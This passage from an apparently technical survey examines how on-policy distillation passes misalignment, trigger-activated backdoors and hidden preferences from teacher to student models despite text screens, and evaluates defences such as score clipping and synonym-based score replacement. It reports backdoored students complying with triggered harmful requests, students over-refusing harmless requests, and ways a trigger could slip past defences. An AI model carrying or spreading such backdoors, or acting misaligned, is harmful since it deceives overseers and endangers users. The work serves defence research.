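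They also fine-tuned students on the teachers' own answers, after the same judge had removed the bad ones. With the best learning rate for each method, those students gave misaligned answers 26% to 30% of the time, compared with 37% to 41% after unscreened on-policy distillation. A developer who switched from such a teacher's screened text to the student's own text would therefore have passed on more misalignment.

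The experiment had no harmless teachers as controls, so its main comparison is between screened and unscreened students. The untrained student is still a reasonable baseline, because the most obvious harmless teacher is the original model, and the student starts as a copy of it. The two would agree on every token, so all the log-ratios would be zero and training would change nothing. On four of the twelve question types, the original Llama model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time. A stricter control would be a student trained with a teacher fine-tuned on good answers to the same questions.

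In the unscreened runs, Llama students gave misaligned answers 59% of the time if their teachers had trained on bad tutoring and 18% if their teachers had trained on bad summaries. The teachers' own rates were 69% and 23%. Since the prompts and the starting model were the same, the difference between the students must come from the teachers.

The result is surprising for sampled-token scoring, because in the earlier three-token example a perfect screen removed about 90% of the push on the unwanted token's logit. One likely reason for the difference is that a reckless answer has no single unwanted token. The teacher can favour slightly less careful wording throughout an answer that the judge would rate at 75, and the student can learn from every word.

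### A behaviour that appears only with a trigger

Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, tested a conditional behaviour in *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*. Their teachers had backdoors like those Luo and colleagues studied, and a small share of the training prompts contained the trigger. They trained the students with reverse KL on the full vocabulary, using four pairs of Llama and Qwen models. The largest pair had a 32-billion-parameter teacher and an 8-billion-parameter student.

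Without screening, the students acquired the backdoor. In one set of runs with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as both teacher and student, the student complied with 89% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and 16% of those that did not.

The researchers then repeated the experiment, but removed harmful answers from the student's rollouts before the teacher scored them. The students still acquired the backdoor. In all four pairs, compliance on triggered requests rose as triggered prompts became more common, and so did the gap between triggered and ordinary requests. The trend was similar in the unscreened runs. Fu, Zheng and colleagues do not report how much text the screen removed, so its strictness is hard to compare with that of the other two screens.

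Comparing triggered and ordinary requests provides a control within each student, because compliance would have risen on both if distillation had only weakened the student's safety training. In a separate test without the screen, the researchers averaged the teacher's log-probabilities for the triggered and ordinary versions of each prompt, so that the scores no longer depended on the trigger. The difference in the student's behaviour between the two versions almost disappeared, which is fairly direct evidence that the scores transmitted the backdoor.

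### Whether leftover references explain the transfer

All these screens missed some of the text they were meant to remove, and the students may have learned from it. In the animal experiments, the screens missed a few dozen of about 15,000 continuations. That seems too few to raise a preference by tens of percentage points, but subtle references could have a large effect if the teacher reacts strongly to them.

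Tang, Anand and Paulo also trained students on the original continuations of the Pile documents, which passed through the same screen, instead of on text the students wrote. This is a better test of whether missed references explain the transfer, because the students of biased teachers and their controls trained on the same fixed set of text, with the same missed references, and only the teachers' scores differed. Every student of a biased teacher still preferred bears more than its control did, with both forward and reverse KL.

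With forward KL on the Pile continuations, a few hundred distinct passages, repeated many times, gave about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 passages did. A person could read those few hundred passages in an afternoon and would find no mention of bears.

Askin and colleagues ran similar checks with misaligned teachers. In one, the original student wrote all its answers before distillation began, so the teacher could not have influenced them. Training the student to match the teacher's full distribution on this text made it about as misaligned as using the teacher's own text did. In another, the text consisted of the reference solutions to 2,000 competition maths problems. Llama students trained on the teacher's probabilities for those solutions gave misaligned answers to 22% of questions across four question types, compared with 6.7% for the original model. A better screen would probably have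 had nothing to remove from correct maths solutions.

But those two checks used forward KL on the full vocabulary, and sampled-token scoring gives the student much less information. The closest evidence for sampled-token scoring is a run in which Llama students wrote their own solutions to maths problems. The students gave misaligned answers 25% of the time, up from 6.7%, compared with 67% for everyday prompts on the same question types. Maths leaves little room for reckless advice, so missed references are an unlikely cause here too. However, any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, and without placebo teachers it is impossible to tell how much of the rise this explains.

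Bad answers that the judge failed to recognise can't explain the results either, because the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, screened the training answers and graded the trained students. Students could have learned a type of bad answer that it missed in screening, but it would also have missed that type in grading. On a sample of 400 answers, the judge agreed with a human reader 88% to 96% of the time, depending on the task.

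The students may have acquired only a habit of mentioning bears, rather than a preference for them, and the same doubt applies to most of the experiments on animal preferences. The bear teachers had trained on documents that mention bears in the middle of unrelated topics, and their students began doing the same. The placebo controls don't rule this out, because the placebo teachers had neither the preference nor the habit. The misalignment and backdoor experiments avoid the problem because their students were graded on what they did in response to a request.

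### The rejection rate as a warning

In the animal experiment, the text that passed the screen looked almost normal, but the screen rejected about six times as much text from the students as from the controls, and the students' rejection rate kept rising during training. The students were writing about the animal more and more often even though none of that writing counted towards their training, so the teacher's scores on other text must have been driving the change.

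A developer could have noticed this long before testing the finished model. Screening programs often discard flagged text, and with it the best evidence that something is wrong. It would be better to keep the rejected text and plot the rejection rate during training. The rate is much easier to interpret next to that of a control run with the same prompts and a trusted teacher. A rejection rate of 25% might be normal for some screens and prompts, but it was clearly abnormal here because the controls' rate was 4%.

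The rejection rate reflects only what the screen can recognise, and the animal screen had a word list made for the trait. It also depends on whether the prompts give the student an opportunity to show the trait. The judge used by Askin and colleagues rejected 15% to 20% of training answers, including incoherent ones, but the finished students gave misaligned answers to more than a third of the test questions. The rejection rate would therefore have underestimated the students' misalignment.

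A backdoor is even harder to notice from the rejection rate. If the trigger appears in 2% of prompts, even a student that always responds to it raises the rate by at most two percentage points. A developer could easily mistake that rise for noise unless they happened to group the rejected answers by what their prompts had in common.

### From bears to hazards

Most of the detailed measurements come from Pythia-160M, which is thousands of times smaller than the largest models that developers now train with on-policy distillation. The students in those measurements also updated only low-rank adapters, as did those of Askin and colleagues. The other two experiments found the same effect in students of up to 14 billion parameters, so size alone probably doesn't explain the results. Tang, Anand and Paulo also found that Pythia-160M could acquire a preference from a teacher's scores by step 4,000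 of its 143,000 pretraining steps, so the effect doesn't seem to be specific to one finished model. These experiments don't show how strong the effect would be in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

The choice of teacher-student pairs is a more serious limitation for anyone considering an unrelated teacher. Askin and colleagues always gave the student the same starting point as its teacher, and Fu, Zheng and colleagues stayed within one model family. Only the animal experiment paired models from different families, and it needed models whose tokenizers largely matched. But developers also mostly choose closely related models, as with Qwen3 and MiMo-V2-Flash, so the experiments resemble actual practice in this respect.

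The animal experiment also made transfer relatively easy. The prompts came from the same kinds of text, in the same proportions, as the documents that had taught the teacher to like bears, so the teacher's preference was likely to affect its scores on the student's writing. A teacher that knows a lot about viruses might score a cookery blog much as a teacher that doesn't would. But a teacher that had learned its preference only from 50 one-line statements, such as "My favorite animal is the lion", also passed it on. Preferences for trees and colours transferred as well.

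The biggest gap in the three experiments is that none measured whether a student gained knowledge it had lacked, hazardous or otherwise. Pythia-160M could already produce the word "bear". The chat models could presumably have given reckless advice or answered harmful requests before distillation, but their safety training mostly kept them from doing so. In each case the teacher made the student more likely to do something it could already do. A student trained on no text about medicine would have to learn facts, not just a tendency.

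A researcher could test a screen directly with the models that Rathi and Radford trained without medical text. They could distil one of these models from an unfiltered teacher, using prompts about other subjects and a screen that rejects medical content, and distil a control from a teacher that had also never seen medical text. If the first student did better than the control on medical exam questions, the screen would have failed to keep medical knowledge out.

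## Which hazards reverse KL passes on: facts, skills and dispositions

Under reverse KL, students pick up a teacher's skills and most of its dispositions fairly easily, but they are slow to learn facts. The usual explanation is that reverse KL can only strengthen what a student is already somewhat likely to write. This is mostly right, but it doesn't explain every result. A developer can also lose the protection against hazardous facts through ordinary changes to the training recipe.

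### Lookup tables and branching trees

Facts and skills are hard to separate in real text, so *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) introduces a task in which each can be taught alone. A fact is an entry in a lookup table, which gives one output digit for each of the 100 possible pairs of input digits. The outputs are random, so a model can't work out an entry it hasn't learned. A question names a table and two four-digit numbers, such as 1234 and 5678. The model has to look up 1 with 5, 2 with 6, 3 with 7 and 4 with 8, then write the four results.

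The skill is carrying out several lookups in the right order. In a chain, such as ((a ∘ b) ∘ c) ∘ d, where ∘ stands for a lookup, each step uses the result of the one before. In a branching tree, such as (a ∘ b) ∘ (c ∘ d), the model has to finish the second branch before it can use the result of the first. The trees in the experiment had seven lookups.

The researchers first trained a student on chains and on 20 of their 25 tables. The student could solve hardly any trees and answer almost no questions about the other five tables. They then trained copies of this student to serve as teachers. One learned the other five tables, one learned trees that used only familiar tables, and one learned both. Each scored at least 97% on its new material.

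Each teacher then scored the student's answers to 20,000 prompts, in three passes, with full-vocabulary reverse KL. In the control runs, the teacher was simply the unchanged student. Averaged over four models with 0.6 billion to 7 billion parameters, the results were:

| Test | Control teacher | Teacher with the skill or the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Trees of shapes not used in training | 0.72% | 79.10% |
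| Single lookups in held-out tables | 0.03% | 13.12% |

With 32 attempts at each question, the students solved 88% of the trees but still only 16% of the lookups. Students of the teacher that knew both also learned to solve trees but did not reliably learn the tables.

This experiment had no text screen, and its conditions made the facts more likely to pass to the student. The prompts were direct questions about the held-out tables, and each of the 500 entries came up about 1,300 times on average. A developer who wanted to keep a subject out of a model would choose prompts that avoid it.

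But 13% probably understates what the students learned, because an answer counts only if all four digits are right. A student that knew 60% of the entries, scattered evenly over the tables, would get all four right only about 13% of the time. The true share would be lower than 60% if students knew some tables well and others not at all. In one wrong answer that Tang and Yang print, the student wrote 0135 instead of 8135, so three of its four lookups were correct. A hazard test that gives no credit for partly correct answers could miss a good deal of learning.

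### The same facts under forward KL

To find the cause, Tang and Yang varied the divergence and the author of the text separately. These are the scores on single lookups in the held-out tables:

| Student | Student's text, reverse KL | Student's text, forward KL | Teacher's text, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.95% | 54.10% | 54.05% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 32.95% | 94.10% | 93.00% |

For facts, the choice between forward and reverse KL made a large difference, but whether the student or the teacher wrote the text made almost none. For trees, the choice of KL made little difference when Qwen3-4B trained on its own text. It solved about 76% of the unseen trees with forward KL and 77% with reverse KL. Both models gave correct worked solutions a higher probability after training on their own text than after training on the teacher's.

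Losses that compromise between forward and reverse KL varied widely in how well they transferred facts. With JSD(0.5), Qwen3-4B got 9% of the held-out lookups right, slightly fewer than with reverse KL. It got only 14% right with a method that adds forward KL where the teacher is uncertain, presumably because a teacher that has memorised a table is rarely uncertain about its entries. With ToDi, which blends the two divergences separately for each token in the vocabulary, it got 64% right, more than with forward KL alone. Knowing that a developer's loss "combines" forward and reverse KL is therefore not enough to tell how well it transfers facts.

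Tang and Yang then tested real facts. They collected 809 questions about events and other information from 2026, too recent for Qwen3-4B-Base to have learned in pretraining. A teacher fine-tuned on the answers got 84.55% right. The student got 11.25% before distillation with reverse KL and 9.64% afterwards, although the training prompts were the same 809 questions. They did not repeat this test with forward KL, so the result alone doesn't show that reverse KL caused the failure.

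A parallel run with a maths teacher raised the student's score on competition problems from 17.41% to 23.88%, a gain of 13 problems out of 201. The news teacher's student gained 4. The maths result is much weaker evidence for the transfer of skills than the trees are.

### The arithmetic of a rare fact

The gradient of reverse KL shows why an unknown fact is hard to learn. Suppose a student gives the right answer a probability of one in a million and puts the rest on a single wrong answer. The teacher gives the right answer 90% and the wrong one 10%. The log-ratio for the right answer is 13.7 and the reverse KL is 2.3, so one step of training raises the right answer's logit, per unit of learning rate, by

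reverse KL: 0.000001 × (13.7 + 2.3) = 0.000016

forward KL: 0.9 − 0.000001 ≈ 0.9

The student's own tiny probability again shrinks the push under reverse KL, which grows quickly as that probability rises:

| Student's probability of the right answer | Push, reverse KL | Push, forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000016 | 0.90 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0011 | 0.90 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.067 | 0.89 |
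| 1 in 10 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

If training could adjust these two logits directly, at a learning rate of 1, the student would need 8 steps of forward KL, or more than 33,000 of reverse KL, to reach a 50% chance of giving the right answer. Nearly all of the reverse KL steps would go toward raising that chance from one in a million to about one in a thousand.

Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, prove a general version of this for a single position. If the token that the teacher favours starts at a small probability p, the time forward KL needs to teach it grows at most in proportion to ln(1/p). For reverse KL with a vocabulary of V tokens, the time grows at least in proportion to

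p^(−1 / (1 + ln(V − 1))) / ln(1/p)

With two tokens, the exponent is −1, and the delay is very long for a rare token. With Qwen3's roughly 150,000 tokens, the exponent is about −0.08, so the guaranteed delay grows very slowly as p falls. The actual delay may be much longer than the guarantee, but a developer can't rely on the theorem alone for protection in a real model.

They also tested the idea on facts about software by prompting a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student for programming interfaces released after the model. They looked at cases where the student at first gave the opening token of the right name a probability of at most one in a thousand. With forward KL, or an equal mixture of forward and reverse KL, the student soon named the right interface as often as its teacher did. It learned much more slowly with reverse KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence. All the runs scored the full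 vocabulary, so the delay wasn't caused by failing to sample the right token.

*Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (Cho, Jeon and Choo, 2026) varied how unlikely a fact was to begin with. The teacher's prompt contained a list of 64 random codes, and the student, the same model without the list, had to learn them from the teacher's scores. With short codes made of digits, students trained with forward KL learned everything they could within 100 steps, while those trained with reverse KL were still improving at step 400. When the codes used a larger set of characters, each correct character was less likely in advance and, as expected from the gradient, reverse KL did worse, while forward KL still did almost perfectly.

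The experiment also revealed a second obstacle, which is that the student has to learn a code from front to back. If the code is ABCD and the student starts its answer with X, the teacher scores continuations of X, which can't teach the student what follows A. The student has to learn to write A before training can teach it to write B after A. With forward KL on the student's own text, recall collapsed for codes longer than a few dozen tokens, but it stayed nearly perfect when the training text contained the correct codes.

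### When knowledge does get through

In the same work, Cho and colleagues found that real documents were easier to learn from than random codes. For each of twenty biomedical papers, they put the paper in the teacher's prompt and trained a student that couldn't see it. Each student then listed up to five answers to each question, scoring 1 point if the first was right, 1/2 if the second was, and so on. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.151 before training, 0.324 after on-policy distillation with reverse KL, and 0.748 when it could read the paper. Across two models and two sets of documents, reverse KL closed 22% to 39% of the gap in score between not having a document and reading it.

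So on-policy distillation with reverse KL can add knowledge, and the failure on the 2026 news questions isn't a general rule. One likely reason for the difference is practice, since each student in the document experiment answered 600 to 1,300 questions about a single document, ten times over. Many answers about a scientific paper can also be partly guessed, unlike a random code. These explanations are guesses, because nobody has compared the two set-ups directly.

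Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) report a far larger gain in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. They taught Qwen2.5-7B about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after its training data ended, such as the earthquake in Myanmar. The teacher was a slowly updated copy of the student with the relevant article and a worked answer in its prompt. The student wrote its own answers without seeing either. Its score on questions about the disasters rose from 0% to 89%, while ordinary fine-tuning on written answers reached 80%. It also scored 98% on indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025.

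This may not be a counterexample to Tang and Yang, although it looks like one. Shenfeld and colleagues derive their method from reverse KL and describe a reverse-KL gradient in an appendix, but say that forward KL worked best in practice. The 89% is therefore good evidence that facts can pass through scores on a student's own text, but not that they do so under reverse KL.

The other evidence comes from off-policy training, where the students trained on fixed inputs and wrote nothing themselves. In some of Behrens and Zdeborová's random-label experiments, students gave the right answer for every item that the teacher had memorised but they had never seen, because the teacher's probabilities were enough to determine its answer to every possible input.

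Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, passed a new ability from a teacher to a student language model with 35 billion parameters that started from the same base model. They trained the teacher on 50,000 examples to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random parameters. The teacher then continued lists of words and answered everyday instructions. The researchers removed any text with digits or words from the task, and removed such tokens from the probabilities that the student had to match. The student's predictions still explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best simple linear formula. Two repeats with other random networks gave similar but weaker results.

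That student was trained with forward KL to match the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens. Another student, trained only on the words the teacher had written, learned to answer in the right format, but its predictions explained none of the variation. The first student must have learned the ability from the probabilities, even though the filter had cleaned them too.

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) tested whether students pick up exam knowledge from their teachers. They fine-tuned teachers on a set of difficult science questions, then distilled them into students using number sequences or answers to unrelated instructions. On the same kind of exam, a small Qwen student scored 1 to 5 percentage points higher than a student whose teacher hadn't seen the questions. The exam has about 200 questions, so the difference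 is two to ten questions, and the smallest gains could easily be chance.

| Experiment | What the student gained | Whose text | What the student matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and Yang, tables | 13% of held-out lookups | Student's | Whole vocabulary, reverse KL |
| Tang and Yang, news | Nothing | Student's | Reverse KL |
| Cho and colleagues | 22% to 39% of the possible gain | Student's | Whole vocabulary, reverse KL |
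| Shenfeld and colleagues | 89% of disaster questions | Student's | Whole vocabulary, probably forward KL |
| Behrens and Zdeborová | Some or all memorised items | Fixed inputs | Teacher's probabilities |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Part of a new ability | Teacher's, filtered | Teacher's top 32 tokens, forward KL |
| Mansurov and colleagues | A few exam questions | Teacher's, off-topic | Teacher's text or probabilities |

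Only the first four experiments were on-policy, and in all four the prompts concerned the facts the student was supposed to learn. The experiments that kept the subject out of the training text were all off-policy. A cautious developer would combine the student's own text, reverse KL and prompts about other subjects, but no experiment in the table does so.

### Whether the skill comes from the teacher

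Students might become more skilled without learning much from the teacher. In *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, Ding and Zhang (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on maths using ordinary distillation from a 4-billion-parameter teacher. They then removed the teacher and gave a fixed score of −0.5 to the 20% of the student's written tokens that it had considered least likely. The student improved about as much as before. A version with larger penalties where the student was less certain reached 50% accuracy on AIME 2024, compared with 35% for distillation.

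Ding and Zhang conclude that much of the benefit of on-policy distillation comes from discouraging a student's unlikely tokens, which often lead to reasoning errors. This could explain the small maths gain in Tang and Yang's experiment. Their control can't rule this out because its teacher is identical to the student, so there are almost no disagreements to penalise.

Removing the student's worst tokens probably wouldn't have been enough for it to solve the trees, because the original Qwen3-4B student solved only 1.45% of one set even with 32 attempts at each tree. The tree skill probably came from the teacher. But the student already knew every table involved and could carry out chains, so it had to learn a new way of combining steps it could already do.

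Both possibilities are bad news for anyone trying to keep out a hazardous skill whose parts are harmless. If a teacher has the skill, reverse KL can pass on the missing way of combining the parts. If Ding and Zhang are right, a student that already has most of the skill might also get better at it while learning from a teacher that lacks it. (Neither team tested a hazardous skill, so this is an inference.)

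### Why most dispositions get through

A disposition usually shows in many small choices between words that the student already uses. Suppose a misaligned teacher gives a careless word a probability of 30%, the student gives it 20%, and both give the remaining probability to one other word. Reverse KL raises the careless word's logit by 0.086, and forward KL raises it by 0.100. The push from reverse KL is more than 5,000 times as large as its push towards the one-in-a-million fact, even though the teacher and student disagree far less about the word than about the fact.

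This fits the results on misalignment from Askin and colleagues, who used a reverse-KL estimate from sampled tokens. It also fits *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, in which students that trained on their own text acquired the preference for bears under either forward or reverse KL. The researchers hadn't adjusted their training settings for forward KL, so it is hard to judge how strongly it passes on the preference compared with reverse KL.

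Strauss and colleagues found the same with refusals. They distilled Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-1.7B on 6,000 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. With token-level training, the student's refusal rates moved towards the teacher's under every divergence they tried. With the sequence-level update, the student refused nearly all the harmless requests, although the teacher refused only 17.5% of them. Refusals are short and formulaic, so once a student starts one, both models assign similar probabilities to the rest. Sequence-level training rewards that similarity, so a student can end up with a disposition that its teacher doesn't have.

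The results were different for a habit of writing in Spanish. Piskorz and colleagues told a teacher to reason in Spanish and counted how often its students did so. Students trained on the teacher's text switched to Spanish almost completely, whether they used forward or reverse KL, and so did students trained on their own text with forward KL. But students trained on their own text with reverse KL mostly kept to English.

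Piskorz and colleagues suggest that a teacher reading an answer that began in English will mostly predict more English, whatever its instructions. Its scores on the student's text then do little to favour Spanish, except perhaps at the first few words. By contrast, a misaligned teacher can favour a careless word in the middle of an answer that the student began carefully.

The comparison also shows that the student's low probability of beginning in Spanish can't be the whole explanation. At the first word of an answer, the prefix is just the prompt, so reverse KL initially gives the student the same training signal there whether the rest of the text is the teacher's or its own. Yet under reverse KL, the student switched to Spanish only when it trained on the teacher's text. Training on Spanish sentences must have changed how the student began its answers, through the parameters that all positions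 share.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that a student trained on its own text still picked up a habit from its teacher. The teacher could see an article and sometimes began its answers with "Based on the text...". The student sometimes did the same, even though its prompt contained no article. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly removed the habit. A developer could try this for any habit that appears mainly at the start of an answer, but it would do little about one that can appear anywhere.

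### How far starting probability explains the results

The results on the random codes and the new programming interfaces fit the explanation that a student must already give a behaviour some probability in order to learn it. Dubiński and colleagues found something similar in off-policy training. Their model could already count letters in words, though unreliably, and a student trained only on a better counter's answers to unrelated instructions improved at counting from 27% to 60%. To learn the ability that was entirely new to the model, a student needed the teacher's probabilities. Shenfeld and colleagues also had difficulty getting a model to write out its reasoning when it didn't already do so.

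The lookup tables fit this explanation less well. Tang and Yang say that a student gives the right answer to an unknown fact a negligible probability. But when they examined the remaining disagreement, they found that students spread their probability over digits they couldn't tell apart. If a student gives each of the ten digits 10% and the teacher gives the right one 99%, reverse KL pushes the right digit up by 0.61 and forward KL by 0.89. That gap is too small to account for 11% accuracy under reverse KL and 54% under forward KL.

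Part of the difference may come from the training settings. Tang and Yang used the same learning rate for both divergences, and Piskorz and colleagues found reverse KL much more sensitive to it. The students' progress on the tables levelled off, but the learning rate was falling towards zero by then, so longer training might have taught them more. Cho and colleagues say the gradient argument concerns only speed within a limited training budget. Given enough training, forward and reverse KL have the same target, a student that matches its teacher exactly.

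Starting probability also can't explain why preferences transfer more easily than facts that start out about as likely. The original Pythia model gave "bear" a probability of only 0.1% after openings about a favourite animal, and reverse KL raised that by tens of percentage points. The names of the new programming interfaces started at similar or lower probabilities, but the model learned them slowly under reverse KL. *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that a behaviour students hardly ever showed at first could spread quickly under reverse KL once enough training prompts called for it.

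The missing factor is probably how much of the training reinforces the same change in the student. A teacher with a preference for bears can nudge the student towards them in any document, and each nudge strengthens the same tendency. But each programming interface has its own name, which the student can learn only from the few prompts that call for it. Similarly, every tree taught the same procedure, while the tables held 500 unrelated entries. No experiment has varied this factor on its own, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

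### What this means for a student with filtered pretraining

None of these students had filtered pretraining like that of Rathi and Radford's medical models. The random tables and codes are the closest substitute, because they can't have been in the student's earlier training data. Results with them suggest that reverse KL partly protects a filtered student from learning specific facts, but gives little or no protection against dispositions. The conclusions below are inferred from these results.

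The protection should be strongest for facts that take many words to state. Suppose the hazard is the maximum dose of ibuprofen, and the student is writing a travel diary. The teacher can favour "ibuprofen" after "so I got some", but it can't score the dose until the student has written the drug's name and enough of a sentence for a number to come next. A text screen that discards rollouts containing the drug's name would remove them before the teacher could score the dose. Screening the student's text can therefore help with long facts, as long as neither the prompt nor a teacher that helps with the sampling supplies the opening words.

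A student is more likely to learn hazardous facts if its training data was imperfectly filtered. If a few stray documents have raised the probability of the right answer from one in a million to one in a hundred, the push from reverse KL is about 4,000 times stronger. Numbers are also easier to teach than names, because a student that knows only that a number comes next already gives each possible digit a substantial probability. A developer could measure this risk before distillation by checking the probability the student gives to the right answers in a private set of hazard questions. Multiple-choice accuracy would be a poor substitute, since a student can score no better than chance while still giving some correct answers a probability of several per cent.

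A first phase of training on teacher-written text, as in Qwen3, can remove much of the protection, even if a filter catches every statement of the fact. The remaining text may still teach the student the subject's vocabulary and the kind of sentence in which the fact would appear, which would give the on-policy phase more to strengthen. It therefore makes sense to measure the student's probabilities after the first phase.

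Switching to forward KL would probably have the largest effect. In the document experiment by Cho and colleagues, changing only the divergence raised the score on the student's own text from 0.324 to 0.450. They also tried a blend that used forward KL, and sampled the next word from the teacher, mainly where the two models disagreed most. The score still reached 0.444 when the teacher supplied only 2% to 3% of the sampling probability. Such a blend has the most effect at positions where the teacher has information the student lacks.

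In *Beyond Owls*, the new ability passed between copies of the same model. Filtering might also block that route, because a teacher trained on unfiltered text normally can't share a base model with a student trained on filtered text. However, different base models didn't stop the preference for bears from passing in on-policy training. The advantage disappears if the developer makes the teacher by training a copy of the filtered student on the hazardous subject, for instance to build a biology specialist and then merge it with other specialists.

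A filtered student could also learn how to use facts it still lacks. Students distilled from Tang and Yang's combined teacher learned to work through trees without reliably learning the new tables. A filtered student with the same gap would fail a closed-book test of the hazardous subject, but it might do well if a user put the missing facts in the prompt.

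## Checks on the prompts, the scores and the finished student

A text screen covers only the student's rollouts. A developer can also restrict the prompts, alter the teacher's scores before they reach the loss, pick a different teacher, or test the student after training. These checks are hard to rank because the experiments on them used different models and hazards.

### Narrowing the prompts

Prompts are the easiest part of the loop to control, because the developer can read them all before training starts, without access to the teacher. In the runs by Askin and colleagues described earlier, students of the same four misaligned Llama teachers gave misaligned answers 67.2% of the time after training on everyday prompts and 24.5% after training on maths problems, even though each pass through the maths set had about six times as many samples. The original model gave misaligned answers 6.7%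 of the time, so switching to maths cut the increase by about 70%.

The obvious drawback of narrow prompts is that a developer who wants a better general assistant can't train it only on maths. Askin and colleagues did not measure how much useful ability the students gained from each set. Narrow prompts may also have broader effects than expected. Training Qwen3 on maths and coding prompts also raised its science scores, and a hazard could spread in the same way.

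The prompts are a poor guide to what kind of misbehaviour to expect. To separate the influence of the text from that of the scores, Askin and colleagues fine-tuned one Qwen3-14B teacher on bad medical tutoring and another on bad summaries of sports articles. Each teacher scored its own answers to a set of prompts and the other's answers to the same prompts. The students then gave misaligned answers at these rates:

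| Teacher that scored the text | Model that wrote the text | Medical tutoring questions | Average of four question types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutor | Medical tutor | 65.2% | 52.8% |
| Medical tutor | Sports summariser | 61.5% | 51.7% |
| Sports summariser | Medical tutor | 5.0% | 12.8% |
| Sports summariser | Sports summariser | 8.5% | 16.4% |

Changing the teacher had a very large effect, but changing the author of the text had little. These students trained on fixed text, so the experiment was not on-policy. Askin and colleagues conclude that the data control how much misalignment reaches the student and the teacher controls where it appears.

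Prompts matter differently for a backdoor, because they have to contain the trigger during training. Luo and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student on 1,000 ordinary prompts plus a few with the trigger. After eight passes through the data, the student complied with 2% of triggered harmful requests when 10 training prompts had contained the trigger, and 66% when 30 had. After sixteen passes, it complied with 67% with 10 such prompts. Anyone screening the prompts would therefore have to find nearly all of those with the trigger, without knowing what it is.

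Fu, Zheng and colleagues tried ONION, an older defence that deletes words that look out of place. Compliance with triggered requests fell from 89% to 31%, which still leaves a usable backdoor. Developers are probably safer collecting their own prompts than using a set that comes with the teacher, since whoever planted the backdoor may also have supplied the prompts that activate it.

### Slowing the transfer

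A developer who doesn't know what the hazard is can still choose a less aggressive way of scoring. Luo and colleagues compared scoring the student's top 16 tokens, scoring the sampled token, and scoring the sampled token with a limit on the size of the score. The last method, which they call Lazy Defense, clips the log-ratio r at a threshold τ:

clipped score = τ if r > τ, −τ if r < −τ, and r otherwise

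The table shows how often students complied with triggered harmful requests when 50 training prompts contained the trigger:

| Teacher → student | Passes through the data | Top 16 tokens | Sampled token | Sampled token, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B → 3B | 4 | 16.0% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| 3B → 3B | 8 | 73.7% | 58.4% | 45.0% |
| 3B → 3B | 12 | 67.0% | 70.3% | 69.5% |
| 3B → 1.5B | 8 | 20.1% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
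| 3B → 1.5B | 12 | 91.3% | 18.6% | 1.0% |
| 3B → 1.5B | 16 | 96.1% | 80.4% | 20.2% |

The student picked up the backdoor fastest with top-k scoring in most settings, and clipping usually slowed the transfer the most. The delay was long enough to matter with the smaller student, but when the teacher and student were the same size, the choice of method made almost no difference by the twelfth pass.

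The earlier example with the unwanted token H helps explain why clipping only delays transfer. H's log-ratio was 4.38, and those of the two harmless tokens were between −1 and 0. Clipping at a threshold of 1 would leave the harmless tokens' scores unchanged and cut the average push on H's logit by about 70%. The remaining push is in the same direction, so a longer run can make up for the reduction.

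Clipping would probably do even less against a disposition that shows in many small choices. The log-ratio for the careless word in the earlier example is only 0.41, so the same threshold wouldn't affect it.

Luo and colleagues checked for only one side effect, a loss of safety on requests without the trigger, and compliance stayed below 4% with all three methods. They did not test maths, coding or other abilities. A method that slows learning in general will probably slow useful learning too, and a developer who trains for longer to compensate loses some of the delay in the backdoor's appearance. The developer also cannot stop training just before the backdoor appears, because measuring its progress requires knowing the trigger.

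### Replacing suspicious scores

Fu, Zheng and colleagues designed a more targeted defence, which looks for scores that change too much when the prompt is reworded. It works like this:

1. A program finds a rare word in the prompt, and a language model replaces it with a synonym and checks that the request still means the same.
2. The student answers the original prompt.
3. The teacher processes the answer twice, once after the original prompt and once after the reworded one.
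4. At each position, the program measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the teacher's two distributions. If it exceeds a threshold, the student learns from the distribution for the reworded prompt.

With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as both teacher and student, this cut compliance with triggered harmful requests from 89% to 15%. Compliance with requests that lacked the trigger also fell, from 16% to 5%. The best threshold was 0.0025, on a scale whose maximum is about 0.69, so the defence has to react to quite small changes. Raising the threshold makes it less effective but preserves more of the student's other abilities:

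| Threshold | Compliance with triggered requests | Following instructions (IFEval) | General knowledge (MMLU) | School arithmetic (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 55.7% | 53.2% | 24.3% |
| 0.0025 | 15.0% | 71.3% | 59.8% | 35.2% |
| 0.01 | 31.7% | 75.0% | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| 0.02 | 40.0% | 78.1% | 64.3% | 35.4% |

Going from the loosest threshold to the recommended one lowers the instruction score by about 7 points and the general knowledge score by about 4. The arithmetic scores varied too much between runs to show a clear trend. The comparison doesn't include a student trained without the defense, so the full drop could be larger.

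The defence assumes that the trigger is a rare word and that a synonym won't also activate the backdoor. A trigger made of common words, or one that depends on the style of the prompt, could get past the defence. It also doesn't protect against a teacher that is reckless whatever the wording, because both of the teacher's distributions would be reckless and the program would not replace either. The defence requires a second teacher pass on every rollout, plus the rewording.

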